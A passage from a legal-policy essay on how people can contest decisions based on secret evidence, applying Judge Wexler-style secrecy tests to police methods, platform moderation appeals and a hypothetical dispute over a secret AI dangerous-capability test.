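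An independent person could read the evidence that the gist leaves out. British special advocates do this, but they are lawyers, not technical experts, and they can barely consult the excluded person once they have read the secret evidence. A technical advocate would be a security-cleared expert who could still ask her client questions after reading the evidence. Courts already have most of the means to control her. *Law Enforcement Privilege* lists conditions that American judges can attach to secret evidence, such as limiting it to experts whom both sides trust, requiring a security clearance, and making the expert read it under supervision in a secure room.

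The advocate's questions could give secrets away. She might hide the real question among decoys. If a man is accused of meeting a recruiter in a café, for example, she could ask where he was on 20 different evenings. The list tells him very little if he is innocent, but if he did meet the recruiter, he will recognise the date and may guess who informed on him. Questions are safer in disputes about software, where an advocate often needs to know how a program works and can ask without mentioning the secret.

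Few people understand both machine learning and a field like virology, and many of them work for an AI company or a regulator. The student could not afford to hire one, so the company or the state would have to pay.

### When the holder refuses

A stricter rule would prevent evidence from counting against someone who cannot see it. British courts apply a version of this rule under public interest immunity. Wexler quotes an American version from *United States v. Coplon* (1950), in which the prosecution supported its case by showing secret wiretap records to the judge alone. Judge Learned Hand said the government could suppress the records, but could not then use them to "fill a gap" in its own evidence.

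This gives the holder a reason to claim less secrecy, but Wexler points out risks in making every police method open to disclosure. Prosecutors might drop charges against dangerous people rather than reveal a method. Police might also find a suspect by a secret method, find the same evidence again by an ordinary one and mention only the second. Similarly, an AI regulator could learn from a hidden test that a model is dangerous but refuse approval over a trivial fault in the paperwork, so the developer would contest the paperwork instead of the test result.

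If the bank will not produce the baker's file, a judge can do more than exclude it from consideration. The judge can draw an adverse inference and assume that the file would hurt the bank's case, for instance because it contains somebody else's phone bill. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) similarly argues that whoever operates an AI system should have to show that a contested decision was fair.

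The default decisions of Appeals Centre Europe come close to an adverse inference, and that inference may often be wrong. When the Centre saw the evidence behind suspensions, it overturned only 35% of them. If those cases were typical, more than 3,000 of its roughly 5,000 default decisions on suspensions favoured users whom the platform had been right to suspend. They may not be typical, because there were fewer than 150 of them and platforms may have sent the evidence when they expected to win. Still, a platform that sends nothing may just have poor records, and the Centre says some platforms claim they cannot find the content.

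A rule like this can be worth having even if its assumption is often wrong, because it should lead the holder to produce the evidence. In Europe it has not done so. Appeals Centre Europe reports that the share of cases in which it receives content has stopped rising. The centre's decisions are not binding, so a platform that loses by default can leave the account suspended.

### Objecting before the check, or after a pass

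People could also contest a check before anyone has to pass it. Lyons and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholar Almada to have a representative sample of the people affected help design a system, so that they can dispute its assumptions while these are still easy to change. For a secret test, a regulator could invite comments on the pass mark, the marking rules and the version of the model it will examine, and withhold only the questions.

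The weakness of consulting on a draft rule is that most people do not yet know how the check will affect them. The Federal Reserve's consultation attracted banks with economists on staff. The baker would not have read a consultation on credit scoring, let alone noticed a line about moving house. Lawmakers should therefore let people challenge a rule later even if they did not comment on the draft.

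Outsiders who doubt a passing verdict need standing, the legal right to bring a dispute. The Digital Services Act gives them something close to it. In 39% of the disputes within the Centre's scope, somebody wanted a platform to remove a post it had decided to leave up. Three civil society groups from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium brought many of the disputes about hate speech. The Centre reviewed the post in more than 1,000 of their cases and overturned the platform's decision in 68% of those. The groups also look for patterns in the results. Most of the Slovak group's cases concerned posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that platforms had not assessed at all. This supports Landau and colleagues' point that challenging one decision can expose an error that affects many.

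The Centre knows of only a handful of these cases in which a platform then carried out the decision. The groups also had the advantage that the posts were public. Outsiders disputing an AI model's pass could test the version on sale but not read the auditor's questions or results. A law could require them to submit examples that others can reproduce, such as five dangerous answers, and then require the auditor to explain why its test missed them. Requiring examples would also discourage competitors from disputing every pass just to cause trouble.

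### Wexler's test for secrecy

All these remedies require somebody to decide what may stay secret, and judges often have to take the word of whoever holds the evidence. American courts ask whether revealing a police method would help criminals evade it, which is true of almost any method. Wexler objects that courts asking this overlook protective orders, under which a judge lets the defence see evidence but punishes anyone who passes it on. Evidence under such an order is still secret, so the judge should ask how much disclosing it to the defence would add to the risk of a leak.

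She proposes that the judge look at how the police treated the information before the dispute began. The judge would check whether everyone who received it signed an agreement and had to give it back, where the police stored it, and whether anyone recorded who read it. The judge should normally order disclosure if the police took no reasonable care, or if a protective order could impose safeguards at least as strict as theirs.

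Lawyers can argue about these questions in open court, since the answers do not reveal the secret. Past conduct is also harder to fake than testimony, because the police would have had to plan the deception before anyone sued.

In *United States v. Budziak*, the FBI claimed secrecy for surveillance software although it had lost the source code and failed to keep track of other copies held by a contractor and its departing employees. The trial judge eventually let the defence examine the software on a computer the FBI chose, with an agent present. These conditions were stricter than the FBI's own practice. Wexler thinks Joseph Pirosko should also have had access to the software used against him, whose developer advertised that it had trained more than 10,000 officers in 102 countries.

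Critics might say that the test punishes the public when the police are careless with something truly dangerous. Wexler replies that a protective order creates only a risk of a leak, that judges could still depart from the default, and that the prospect of disclosure would give the police a reason to be more careful. Police might instead put strict safeguards on everything, however harmless. She answers that strict secrecy is a burden on the police, because it limits who can use a method and makes it hard to share with other forces. Strict safeguards would not guarantee a right to secrecy either, and even an excessively strict protective order is better for the defence than seeing nothing. She concedes that her test may not help against officers who are hiding their own misconduct, since they will accept almost any burden to keep it secret.

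Judges may also prefer the vague test, which spares them difficult rulings on whether a method is lawful. Wexler admits this but thinks a few willing judges would be enough to expose bad methods, because they could publish their conclusions even if the method stayed secret. Protective orders might also keep misconduct from the public, or a later judge might lift them. Wexler replies that courts should decide such questions separately. This is her least satisfying reply, because a defendant may win access to the evidence while everyone else affected by the method learns nothing.

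### A failed biology test, from notice to ruling

Wexler wrote about the police, but a judge could put the same questions to an AI regulator. In a hypothetical country, AI models must pass a secret test of dangerous biological knowledge before release. The test has 400 questions, and a model fails if it gives real help with more than 20. Publishing the questions would tell attackers what to ask and let developers train their models to pass. One developer's model fails because it gives real help with 31 questions.

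1. *Day 1, notice.* The regulator sends the developer the score, a hash of the model it tested, the published marking rules and a gist, which says that 19 failures concern laboratory technique and 12 concern obtaining materials. Until the dispute ends, the developer may release the model only with a filter that blocks questions about biology.
2. *Day 8, open objections.* The developer complains that the regulator tested the model without its usual safety filter. The regulator answers that its rules require this because users find ways round filters. The tribunal considers the objection, although the developer did not raise it when the rules were open for comment, and rejects it.
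3. *Day 12, access.* The developer asks for a cleared biologist to read the 31 questions and answers. The regulator says that a leak would ruin the test. The tribunal asks how it has protected the questions so far. Six of its staff have read them, and 12 outside biologists wrote them in a locked room, on computers with no network connection, after signing an agreement. The tribunal can impose the same conditions on the developer's expert, so it orders access for her. It keeps out the developer's own staff, who could use the questions to train the next model.
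4. *Day 15, refusal.* The regulator still withholds four of the 31 questions, which came from an intelligence agency and which no outside biologist has seen. The tribunal cannot match that level of secrecy. It lets the regulator keep them but rules that they may not count, which leaves 27 failures.
5. *Day 20, consultation.* The expert notices that nine answers contain a formatting mark she does not recognise. She asks the developer what it means, and the tribunal clears the question the same day because it reveals no biology. The mark shows that the model is copying from a document the user supplied. In those nine cases, the tester had pasted in the dangerous text, and the marking rules count only help that the model adds.
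6. *Day 40, ruling.* Eighteen failures remain, which is within the limit. The tribunal cancels the fail but does not declare a pass. It orders another examiner to test the model within 30 days, using new questions that a cleared expert may read.

When a mistaken pass could be catastrophic, cancelling the verdict and testing again is a better response to withheld evidence than deciding for the developer by default. The developer might reasonably complain that it has beaten the case against it and still has no approval. But the four withheld answers could be the most dangerous of all. A wrong pass could help someone make a weapon, whereas a dispute body that wrongly decides for a user by default may lead a platform to restore an account it should have closed.

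A second test by a new examiner works only if it is open to challenge. If the new examiner also relies on secret questions, the developer could go from test to test without ever getting a verdict it can contest. At some point the tribunal would have to choose between allowing the release of a model that may be dangerous and accepting a fail that nobody outside the government has checked.

### Delay, gaming and leaks

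The developer in this example waits up to 70 days for a result. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to decide much simpler disputes. A temporary release with the biology filter reduces the harm from waiting, provided the filter works. The baker has no such interim option, and by the time she wins, another tenant may have taken her shop. Short deadlines matter most to people like her, which is another reason to put them in the law.

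A developer might appeal just to learn about the test. The regulator can limit this by replacing every question that an expert has read. If ten developers a year each dispute 31 questions, the regulator may have to write up to 310 new ones, or more than three quarters of the test. That is expensive, but it would have to replace some questions anyway as they became known. It could charge developers part of the cost but exempt small companies and individuals.

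Leaks are the most serious objection, and Wexler's test does not fully meet it. Suppose that each reader has a 1% chance of leaking the questions, independently of the others. With *n* readers, the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.99^*n*

Adding the developer's expert to the 18 existing readers raises the chance from 16.5% to 17.4%. If only two people had read the questions, adding her would raise it from about 2% to about 3%, which is also an increase of slightly less than one percentage point. The regulator's earlier conduct therefore shows that it has accepted such risks before, but not that one more reader is harmless.

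However, the regulator accepted the risk of 12 outside readers to write good questions. If it refused to accept one more reader to check whether it had marked the answers correctly, it would have to explain why. This argument weakens as appeals accumulate, since ten appeals with ten different experts would raise the chance of a leak to about 25%. Having a panel of two experts handle all the appeals would keep the chance to about 18%, but developers would have to accept an expert they had not chosen.
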